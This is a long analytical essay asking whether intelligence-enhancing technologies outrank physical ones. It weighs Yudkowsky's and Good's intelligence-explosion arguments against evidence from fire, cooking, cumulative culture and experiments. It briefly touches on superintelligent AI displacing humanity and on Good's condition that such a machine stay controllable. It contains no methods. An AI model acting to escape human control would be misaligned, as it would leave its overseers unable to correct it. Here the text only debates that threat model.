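# Do technologies that affect thinking matter more than other transformative technologies?

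## The claim that intelligence is the source of human power

Transformative technologies are inventions that change how whole societies live, work or fight. Many familiar examples, such as fire, the steam engine and fertiliser, act on matter, while writing and the computer act on thought. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1960s that technologies that act on thought matter more than the rest. They argue that humans owe every tool they have to their intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence, or supplies more of it, acts on the source of all other tools and should outrank even a cure for cancer or travel to other planets.

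Intelligence here means the ability to model the world and find actions that reach goals. It includes everything human minds can do that chimpanzee minds cannot, such as bargaining and storytelling, so it is much broader than what an IQ test measures. A physical technology acts directly on energy, materials, food, bodies or transport. A cognitive technology may raise the ability of brains, as iodised salt does for children whose diet lacks iodine; store, share or coordinate thought, as writing and money do; or do thinking outside brains, as computers and AI do. People who make the argument usually have better brains or AI in mind, and evidence about writing or money only partly applies to those.

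### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the argument its best-known form in MIRI's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He asks the reader to imagine life on Earth five million years ago, when predators with teeth and claws had long competed with prey that had shells, horns and venom, and neither side had won. Suppose someone then predicted that a soft animal with weak fingers would one day set off nuclear explosions and manipulate DNA. There would have been good reasons to call this absurd. Cutting stone takes steel, and there were no steel blades on the savanna. Melting metal takes more heat than any animal's body produces, and fingers are far too big to handle a molecule. These obstacles were real, but people overcame them by making tools and using those to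 make better tools. Yudkowsky is arguing against sceptics who think an AI can do nothing interesting until a programmer builds it a robot body.

He also answers some common objections. Some people say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, and Yudkowsky replies that charisma also comes from the brain. Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that people used intelligence to invent guns. When people ask where an AI would get money, he points out that the first *Homo sapiens* had none either. Humans invented money, and it works only among those who believe in it.

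Yudkowsky observes that a visit to Mars captures the imagination. But he thinks it just sounds wrong to promise that visit along with a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers), and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity. He attributes this reaction to a failure of imagination, because "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". That trick is intelligence, and the fact that nobody can yet say exactly how it works is no evidence that it is weak.

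In a five-minute talk the same year, Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees. He said that people who hear "intelligence" and picture a college professor are thinking of small differences among humans, while the difference that reshaped the planet is between humans and apes. Humanity did not rise to prominence by lifting heavier weights than other species, he argued, so soldiers with bionic arms would matter less than improved minds. He added that if intelligence is the source of technology, technology that improves intelligence would help produce further improvements. People with brain–computer interfaces would design better interfaces, whose users would design better ones still. Even a little improvement, he said, would make the process accelerate, like a pen balanced on its end that starts to tip.

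### Good's last invention, and the book of 2025

Yudkowsky credited the loop to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, and thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In his famous version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

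Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also attached a condition to his claim about the "last invention", which was that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this condition in full.

Good's reasoning does not draw on human history, and it would work the same way if humans had come to dominate the Earth through strength or luck. Yudkowsky combined it with an account of the human past, and the two have been presented together since. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI that surpasses human minds. They argue that intelligence is the special power that made humans the dominant species. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*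 (Hiscott, 2025) reports their inference that a greater intelligence would take that position away. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book, quotes a passage in which they describe the path from agriculture through writing to science as a modest cascade of intelligence, yet one so fast that people walked on the Moon before any other species mastered fire. They concede that a cascade among machines would eventually hit physical limits, but point out that a supernova does too.

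### What the origin claim asserts

The argument conflates three claims. The origin claim is that human technology and power came from human intelligence. The leverage claim is that improving cognition now does more than a comparable improvement in anything else. The feedback claim is that better cognition helps build still better cognition, so gains compound. Anyone deciding which technology to fund, speed up or fear needs the leverage claim or the feedback claim, but nearly all the evidence in Yudkowsky's essay is for the origin claim.

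Even that claim can look empty, because if intelligence is whatever human minds do and chimpanzee minds do not, it trivially accounts for most of what people have and chimpanzees lack. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu suggested taking a sentence about what an AI will achieve through its superior intelligence, replacing "intelligence" with "magic", and seeing whether it predicts anything different. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains amounts to defining power, and would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, doubted that any useful concept of intelligence is broad enough to cover very different kinds of system.

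One of XiXiDu's readers sensibly replied that "the cheetah won because it is fast" is a real explanation, even though it leaves out the muscles, because the cheetah might have won through a head start instead. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, similarly defends loose definitions by noting that people could point at fire and ask why it was hot long before they knew what it was. His working definition of intelligence is efficient optimisation across domains, or the ability to hit narrow targets in a large space of possibilities, in many fields and with little computation. He and Soares later divided the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that prediction has an objective score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Steering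 has no such standard, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes.

Under definitions of this kind, the origin claim is not true by definition, because a person can be intelligent without being powerful. A brilliant engineer alone on an island may understand metallurgy perfectly and still have no ore. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. The origin claim is therefore an empirical claim that modelling and planning were the main source of human power, ahead of hands, population size, climate and underground fuels.

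The claim that intelligence is the source of human power is safest when "intelligence" is defined most broadly, to include memory, language, imitation, planning and much else. But a particular technology usually improves one or two of these abilities. Only an AI that could do everything a human mind does would supply them all, and even then we could not tell from history how valuable a second supply would be.

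Comparing humans with chimpanzees does not show how much power a given increase in intelligence brings. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the comparison is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet they do not rule over leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. This looks more like a threshold that only humans have crossed than a steady relationship between intelligence and power. Researchers disagree about what the threshold is. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes the work of Cantlon, who thinks that differences of degree in general mental capacity added up to a difference in kind. Others credit culture, which hands down knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. There may or may not be another threshold above humans, and Yudkowsky's comparison is compatible with either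 possibility.

### Total value and marginal value

The origin claim concerns the total value of intelligence, while the leverage claim concerns its marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. Economists use this distinction to explain why a person with a full well will pay a great deal for a diamond and almost nothing for another litre of water, even though everyone would die without water. Intelligence could likewise be as precious as water in total while one more unit of it, in a particular place and year, was worth very little.

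Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has asked what this means for AI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed that people study "the marginal returns to intelligence". His illustration, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force. It needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Planes and pilots are complements: each is worth more when there is more of the other. The scarce input, here planes, is the bottleneck. (Substitutes are inputs that can replace each other, as a remote-controlled aircraft may replace a pilot in the cockpit.)

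A toy formula makes the gap between the two claims exact. Let output $Y$ depend on intelligence $I$ and on everything else $R$, such as energy, materials and equipment:

$$Y = I^{a}R^{1-a}, \qquad 0<a<1.$$

Without intelligence there is no output, so the origin claim is true. But there is also no output without energy or materials, so a historian could equally credit all of civilisation to coal and wheat. If $a$ is 0.2, doubling intelligence while holding everything else fixed raises output by about 15 per cent, whereas doubling everything else while holding intelligence fixed raises it by about 74 per cent. If $a$ is 0.8, the two figures are reversed. The origin claim is true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one describes our world.

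Yudkowsky's reply about guns has this difficulty. People used their intelligence to invent guns, but that does not help an unarmed genius who is facing one now. The genius may do very well given years, a workshop and some allies, so how much intelligence helps depends on the time and other resources available. The reply about money has the same limit. It took whole societies to establish money, and one clever newcomer still has to earn, borrow or steal it.

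None of this refutes the leverage claim, and intelligence may still be the scarce input. Yudkowsky notes that the upper limit on how clever minds get has held for tens of thousands of years, while people multiplied their supplies of energy and materials many times over. MIRI adds that the limit may be accidental, because the human birth canal, which can widen only so far before it hinders walking, limited the growth of the brain. By contrast, it says, giving an AI ten times the computing power may only require connecting ten times as many chips. But a shortage of very clever minds does not imply a shortage of thought. The amount of thinking has grown, since there are billions more people than when farming began, and they have schools and libraries.

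Intelligence may also find ways around bottlenecks. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky contrasts a thinking agent with a heap of uranium. The uranium will not push out a neutron-absorbing rod, but an agent that meets an obstacle looks for another route. For example, a commander short of planes can design a cheaper plane. To the extent that thought can substitute for a scarce input in this way, its marginal value stays high. That extent surely differs from field to field. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that thinking cannot replace experiments, which is easiest to judge where experiments are slow, as in cancer research.

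### How gains could compound

A modest improvement can still matter enormously if it leads to others. Suppose that one unit of improvement in cognition makes possible a further improvement of $k$ units, which makes possible $k^2$ more, and so on. For $k$ below one, the total is

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

At $k=0.5$ the total improvement is twice the original gain, and at $k=0.9$ it is ten times the original gain. At $k=1$ or above the total has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the process stops it. Yudkowsky takes the letter from nuclear physics, where $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The first human-made pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. He offers the pile as a simple illustration and warns against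 treating it as an argument by analogy.

Yudkowsky gives reasons for very different values of $k$ for thinking. It could be well below one, because many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step of progress. In that case, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. It could be slightly above one, since the world economy, full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Or it could be much larger, because an AI might be able to enlarge its own brain or speed up its own neurons, which farmers, scientists and programmers could never do. Yudkowsky leans towards a large value. In his 2007 talk he was certain that any small improvement would tip the pen, but by 2013 he treated the value of $k$ as an open problem.

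Amodei expects a smaller number because he thinks that, although AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, diminishing returns to intelligence will weaken the effect. A critic in the online discussion *Dario Amodei* replied that Amodei gives no reason why progress should pause near the level of the best human minds. History cannot settle the disagreement, because people have so far improved their tools, schools and books but not the design of their brains. The origin claim therefore does not establish the feedback claim either. Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity explains how the loop could work, but not how much better each machine would be than the last, or how many factories and years the next one would need.

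### Four ways to matter more

People who rank technologies often use different measures. The most direct is welfare, meaning how much longer or better people live because of the technology. The right comparison is with what would have happened without it, given the next best alternative. If a drug saves a million lives a year but an equally good rival would have arrived five years later, its contribution is five million lives, however long doctors prescribe it.

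Economists more often measure contributions to growth. As a rule of thumb for small changes, if an input accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent more productive, total output rises by about 0.2 per cent. The rule fails for large changes to inputs that are cheap but essential, and growth figures exclude anything without a price, such as a year of healthy life.

A technology may also matter because of the other technologies it makes possible. Yudkowsky uses this measure in his list of feats, and so does the research group Forethought in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which centres on the prospect that AI researchers could bring about a century's worth of new technology in a decade. This measure has its own problem, because every new technology depends on several things. The aeroplane needed an engine, fuel and light materials as well as an idea, and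 advocates of any one of these can give it all the credit.

The remaining measure is irreversible effect on humanity's future. Extinction is the clearest case, and lasting settlement beyond the Earth might be another. Good's opening sentence about survival and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book both concern this kind of effect. A technology can matter a great deal on this measure by doing harm, as it can on welfare.

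The economists' term "general purpose technology" comes closest to measuring a technology by the other technologies it makes possible. It means a technology that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give electricity and the internet as examples. They regard even these as "normal" technologies and see no need to treat AI as a separate species. Electricity is a physical technology, and it lights operating theatres, smelts aluminium and runs computers. Intelligence is therefore not the only power with many different uses, and the length of Yudkowsky's list does not by itself show that cognitive technologies matter most.

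Ten cases can test the argument, each at a different step. Fire tests whether a source of energy helped to make human intelligence in the first place, and language tests whether shared learning produced what is credited to individual minds in the argument. Writing, money and printing test the value of storing and coordinating thought. The steam engine tests how far energy can transform an economy, and synthetic fertiliser tests what happens when food is the bottleneck. Iodised salt and leaded petrol test how much a direct change to the ability of brains matters. Early computers test how much growth cheap calculation brings, and AI since 2022 tests whether the feedback has begun. A cure for cancer allows a comparison between one great medical gain and a tool for finding many, and settlement on Mars tests whether a physical technology could do most for humanity's long-term future.

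## Fire and cooking

Yudkowsky credits intelligence with taming fire, among other feats, but fire may also have contributed to intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy, and cooked food provides more of it than raw food. Some researchers think that human ancestors could not have evolved brains like ours without cooking. If so, a physical technology helped produce the intelligence that the origin claim treats as the source of everything else. Testing this means comparing when people first used fire, when they learned to make it, and when their brains grew. Using fire is easier than making it, since a person can carry a burning branch away from a bush fire without knowing how to light one.

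### The hearth at Barnham

The oldest good evidence of fire-making comes from a disused clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk, England. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch of reddened clay, about 55 by 30 centimetres, in a soil that formed more than 400,000 years ago. Stone tools were densely scattered around it. Heat had cracked or reddened three-quarters of them and shattered four handaxes.

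The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* reports that lightning can also bake clay and that the team took four years to rule out a wildfire. Infrared tests showed that some of the clay had passed 750 °C. Its magnetic minerals most resembled those in samples the team had heated in the laboratory at least twelve times, for four hours each. The clay also held mostly the heavy soot compounds that campfires leave close by, rather than the lighter ones that drift in from distant fires. People had evidently burned wood repeatedly on the same spot.

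They could still have taken the flame from a bush fire. The argument that they lit it themselves depends on two small fragments of pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. Studies of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region had found no pyrite, and the nearest recorded source is a quarry 12 kilometres away. Davis and colleagues infer that people brought the pyrite to Barnham to make fire. Neither fragment was in the hearth. One lay among heated flints about 45 metres away, and the other may have moved from its original position. The inference is good, but it relies on the mineral's rarity in the region and on evidence from a single site. The next-oldest evidence of fire-making, wear on French handaxes that Neanderthals had struck with pyrite, is only about 50,000 years old. Nobody knows whether the skill was common in between, or whether people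 lost and rediscovered it.

Excavators have found no human bones at Barnham, but the fire-makers there were probably early Neanderthals. In Josh Davis's *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, an article for London's Natural History Museum, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer infers this from a skull of about the same age found at Swanscombe, which almost certainly belonged to an early Neanderthal. *Homo sapiens* was evolving in Africa at the time, so the fire-makers were our relatives rather than our direct ancestors.

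### The cooking hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham and his colleagues proposed in 1999 that cooking made the human body and brain possible. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, sets out the reasoning. Apes in tropical forests can live on fruit and herbs all year. Human ancestors moved into more open country, where fruit and herbs ran short in the dry season, and had to fill the gap with meat and starchy roots. Both are hard to chew and digest raw. Cooking softens them, so the eater absorbs more energy and uses less on digestion. A species that cooks can manage with smaller teeth and a shorter gut, and can support a larger brain. Wrangham dates the change to *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago with smaller teeth, longer legs and a body much like ours.

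The best evidence comes from living people. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* cites findings that people today cannot get enough energy from uncooked wild food, even if it includes meat. Gowlett says the hypothesis is in a sense already proved, since all modern humans need cooked food, and that the difficulty is dating when the need began. The date matters because a species that had cooked for 400,000 years might lose the ability to live on raw food even if its brain had reached full size before it started cooking.

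### Two energy budgets

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, worked out how long an ancestor would have had to eat each day to run its brain on raw food. Leaving out a small correction for the brain's own weight, their model is

$$H \times 25.4\,M^{0.526} = 70\,M^{0.75} + 6N.$$

Here $H$ is hours of feeding per day, $M$ is body mass in kilograms and $N$ is the number of neurons in billions. The left side is the energy eaten, in kilocalories. To estimate it, they divided the calculated daily energy need of each of eleven primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, by the hours that species spends feeding. The first term on the right is a standard formula for the energy a resting body uses. The second is the energy the brain uses, at 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a figure from Herculano-Houzel's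 *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011).

In this model, energy needs grow faster than intake as animals get bigger, so a large ape has little energy to spare for neurons. Gorillas already feed for nearly eight hours a day on average and sometimes for ten, and after long rain they rest less to catch up on feeding. On raw food, *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed to feed for more than eight hours a day, and *Homo sapiens* for more than nine. A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons uses about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 520 for the brain. At 237 kilocalories an hour, eating that much raw food would take 9.3 hours, including a little over two for the brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that cooking probably removed this limit. They added that it freed time for social life and other demanding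 activities, in which extra neurons would have been useful.

In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016), Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues built a similar model and reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the same energy use per neuron but raised the figure for the body's energy use from 70 to 103 to allow for physical activity. That change alone makes a raw diet harder to live on. But they also dropped the assumption that intake per hour depends on body size, and tried several fixed rates instead. At 500 kilocalories an hour, they found five or six hours of foraging would support a human-sized brain.

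Applying both sets of assumptions to the same 70-kilogram person shows which one decides the matter:

| Daily energy need | Hours at 237 kcal per hour | Hours at 500 kcal per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Resting body, 2,210 kcal | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Active body, 3,010 kcal | 12.7 | 6.0 |

The disagreement is almost entirely about how much energy an early human could get per hour of finding and eating raw food. Cornélio and colleagues based their higher rate partly on the San of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania, who obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories in three to five hours of foraging a day. But these people cook, and they hunt with weapons that *Homo erectus* did not have. Their foraging hours are also a poor match for the feeding hours of apes, which include a lot of chewing. The lower rate errs in the other direction, because it comes from primates that live mostly on plants, while *Homo erectus*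 had stone tools and ate meat. The true rate is probably between the two. National Geographic noted that the 2012 study did not show whether meat alone would have been enough, and that Wrangham wanted estimates of how fast primates can digest raw animal food.

Neither equation includes cooking. Cooking would raise the energy obtained per hour, but so would eating meat, marrow, or roots pounded with a stone. If the resting human in the table fed for 6.8 hours a day, as chimpanzees do, they would need about 325 kilocalories an hour, 37 per cent more than the primate formula allows. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2025) cites estimates that cooking makes starch 14 to 23 per cent more digestible, protein about 13 per cent and fat about 4 per cent. Better digestibility would therefore close only part of the gap, and the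 rest would have to come from faster chewing, less energy spent on digestion, or richer ingredients.

Experiments on mice have not settled how much cooking helps. An earlier study found that mice did better on cooked meat and tubers than on raw. Cornélio and colleagues repeated the meat test, feeding mice raw or roasted beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed similarly, although the mice on roasted beef ate more. Roasting drives off fat, which may explain the result. They did not test tubers, for which the case for cooking is stronger.

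### Comparing the dates

The brain volumes below come from the fossils that Cornélio and colleagues compiled. For comparison, they give a range of 1,250 to 1,400 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens*.

| Years ago | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Evidence of fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | *Homo habilis*, 510–650 | None |
| 1.8 million | Early *Homo erectus*, about 860 | Possibly the first use, in a South African cave |
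| 1.5 million | *Homo erectus*, up to 1,030 | Burnt material at open sites in Kenya, perhaps from wildfires |
| 790,000 | *Homo antecessor*, 1,100–1,150 | Repeated hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel |
| 400,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis*, 1,100–1,370 | Hearths at many sites, and fire-making at Barnham |

*New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) examines the bones of small animals that owls had eaten and coughed up inside the South African cave. The team tested 32 white and grey bones from one layer with infrared and by checking whether they glowed under blue light, and both methods identified all 32 as burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. However, the layer is between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, a wide range that Nick Ashton, the archaeologist who led the work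 at Barnham, points out in Mehra's *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago* (2026). Yolanda Fernández-Jalvo, a co-author of the study, rules out cooking there because, she says, people only occasionally carried fire in from outside.

Brains began to grow before any known use of fire, and *Homo erectus* had reached 1,000 cubic centimetres long before the first clear hearths. Cornélio and colleagues found that brain volume rose roughly in a straight line over time, and that adding the evidence of fire did not improve the fit. They concluded that fire was a result of advanced cognition, not its cause. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) argues that keeping a fire going takes planning, which would have been hard for a creature with a brain little larger than an ape's. *Homo erectus* may have evolved its small teeth and gut without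 cooking over its own fires. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* suggests that it could have cut, pounded and fermented food, or picked up what a wildfire had already cooked.

The missing hearths are weaker evidence against early cooking than they seem, because wind and rain remove ash and charcoal far more easily than stone tools. Gowlett counts hundreds of archaeological sites between two million and one million years old, and at most five of them preserve signs of burning. People may have cooked for a very long time without leaving evidence that survived. The straight line does not exclude cooking either, since meat and stone tools could have supported the early growth and cooking the later growth.

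That sequence fits the dates best. *Man the Fat Hunter* (Ben-Dor, Gopher and colleagues, 2011) dates the start of regular fire use to about 400,000 years ago, and Davis and colleagues note that brains approached their modern size between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago. Cooking almost certainly did not start the growth of the human brain, but it may well have supplied energy for the last part of that growth.

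### Cause in both directions

If cooking did supply the energy for larger brains, fire and intelligence each helped to produce the other. Tending a fire required a fairly capable brain, and cooking then made a larger brain possible. The toy formula in the previous section treated intelligence and everything else as separate inputs, but here one input raises the other, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

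Extra food can go into bigger bodies or more children instead of bigger brains, and it builds brains only where cleverer individuals leave more descendants. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that keeping fires may have given cleverer people this advantage. They think that people first kept fires to smoke meat and to drive predators away from it, because a single hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if nothing rotted or was stolen. Making and tending such fires was mentally demanding, which may have favoured larger brains. They admit that little is known about how well fire deterred the predators of the time. If they are right, fire helped to produce intelligence both by supplying energy and by being difficult to make and tend.

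A defender of the origin claim can point out that other savanna animals also encountered fires started by lightning. Hawks still hunt along the edges of bush fires, and savanna chimpanzees are familiar with them, yet only human ancestors took fire home. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that intelligence was necessary, which few people doubt, and not that it came first or was the only cause.

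Cooking is also a real example of the loop in the feedback claim, since better minds led to better food, which in turn led to better minds. The loop ran very slowly because minds improved through natural selection, over hundreds of thousands of years. We can therefore infer little from its pace about how fast engineers could improve a machine.

### Why the first fire-makers did not take over

Neanderthals could make fire and were skilled at using it, and their brains, at 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, were at least as large as ours. Gowlett describes lumps of pitch from a Neanderthal site in Germany. Making pitch from bark required keeping a fire at high temperature for several hours. Yet Neanderthals never dominated the planet, and they died out about 40,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* did not do much better at first. Our species is at least 195,000 years old and had fire throughout, but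 it took up farming only about 12,000 years ago.

Fire is much more useful in combination with other discoveries. The hottest clay at Barnham had been heated above 750 °C, but copper melts at 1,085 °C, and reaching that temperature takes a furnace and a forced draught. Smelting copper also requires knowing which rocks contain it. Each of these discoveries had to survive until somebody made the next one.

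The use of fire may not have survived everywhere. Gowlett notes that some major European sites from before 400,000 years ago have no burnt material, and that the later Neanderthal record also has significant gaps. Some of these gaps may be accidents of preservation, but others may mean that people had no fire. Researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared. One possible explanation is that they lived in small, scattered groups, which lose skills easily. If the only person in a band who could strike a fire died before teaching anyone, the others would have had to wait for lightning or find a neighbour with a fire.

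## Language and learning from others

If a band of Neanderthals lost its only fire-maker, it lost the skill of making fire, even though the survivors' brains hadn't changed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks much of human history works this way. In his view, people are powerful because they learn from one another, and a group's technology depends on how many people its members can learn from and how accurately they copy. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and tools that people improve gradually until no individual could have invented them alone. If cumulative culture is the main source of human power, people who make the argument from intelligence are crediting individual minds with what whole populations did.

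One of Henrich's examples is manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, rinse and boil the roots over several days to make them safe. Someone experimenting alone would soon find that boiling removes the bitter taste and would probably skip the other steps, because chronic cyanide poisoning takes years to show. The cooks follow the whole recipe without knowing what each step is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses this case and points out that people who don't know why a technique works will often be unable to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change.

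Language helps with both copying and explaining. A learner can watch someone grate a root, but needs words to find out what happened to a neighbour who skipped a step ten years ago. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, review two decades of laboratory experiments and report that improvements accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk. Language is an unusual cognitive technology because the capacity to learn one is part of the human brain, while each particular language was made and handed down by people.

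### The Tasmanian example

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that over roughly the next 8,000 years the islanders lost a series of valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. He thought this happened because isolation had left them with too few people to learn from, not because their minds had got worse.

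In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. A typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for harder skills. Results vary by an amount $\beta$, so a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the likelier it is that somebody will. With $N$ learners, the average change in skill per generation is

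$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577),$$

and the skill survives only if $N$ is at least $e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}$. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, 84 learners are enough. If it is seven times $\beta$, the skill needs about 620 learners, and at nine times about 4,550. A population that shrinks from several thousand to several hundred will therefore keep its easy skills and lose its hardest ones. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, notes that the same way of learning produces both results.

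Archaeologists dispute whether this happened in Tasmania. *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (Leiden University, 2016) reports that Krist Vaesen and three colleagues found that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the predictions of such models. They also found no data linking population size to the rate of innovation. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review which concluded that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes and clothes. Henrich, by contrast, counts warm clothing among the losses.

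The model's result also depends on what makes a skill hard. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, simulated techniques whose steps interact, so that changing one step can spoil another. They compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger population did better at simple techniques, but its advantage became inconsistent as the steps interacted more. One reason is that copying errors add up. If learners copy each step of a ten-step technique correctly 95 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of them will get at least one step wrong. Good practitioners also stood out less from poor ones, so learners more often copied a poor one. Small groups probably sometimes lose skills by accident, but Tasmania is weak evidence that population size explains much of human technology.

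### Apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared human and ape minds before schooling had added to the difference between them. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks involved learning solutions by watching, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds of task.

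| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching (social) | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick (physical) | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that humans do not just have "more cerebral horsepower" than apes. Among the social tasks, learning by watching contributes most to the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the gap falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

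The children's brains were still growing, though, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so equal scores on the physical tasks do not mean that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about objects. The children had also been talking for about a year, which may have helped them with the social tasks. Humans ran every test, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, but Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with other apes. They also allow that humans may instead specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children beat the chimpanzees at three physical tasks that required judging causes before acting.

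Learning from others is something brains do, so the toddlers' results support the broadest version of the origin claim, but they count against the narrower version that humans came to dominate because they were individually better at solving problems.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, and the maximum possible was about 154. The students also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The average score was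 4.6 for the first students in the chains and 4.5 for the last.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass lies, but most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried settings that fitted it and understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

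Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, praises its design in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but points out that "learners do not tinker at random". The students avoided settings that would obviously have slowed the wheel, so they must have understood something.

Two later experiments cast doubt on how the Lille team had measured understanding. A French team rebuilt the apparatus and gave its students longer tests, and *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that their understanding improved along with the wheel. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the ten-pair test were again unrelated to wheel speed, but people who built faster wheels wrote better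 theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. People can clearly improve a device they understand poorly, but the stronger claim that their understanding does not improve at all depends on a doubtful test.

### Reasoning and company

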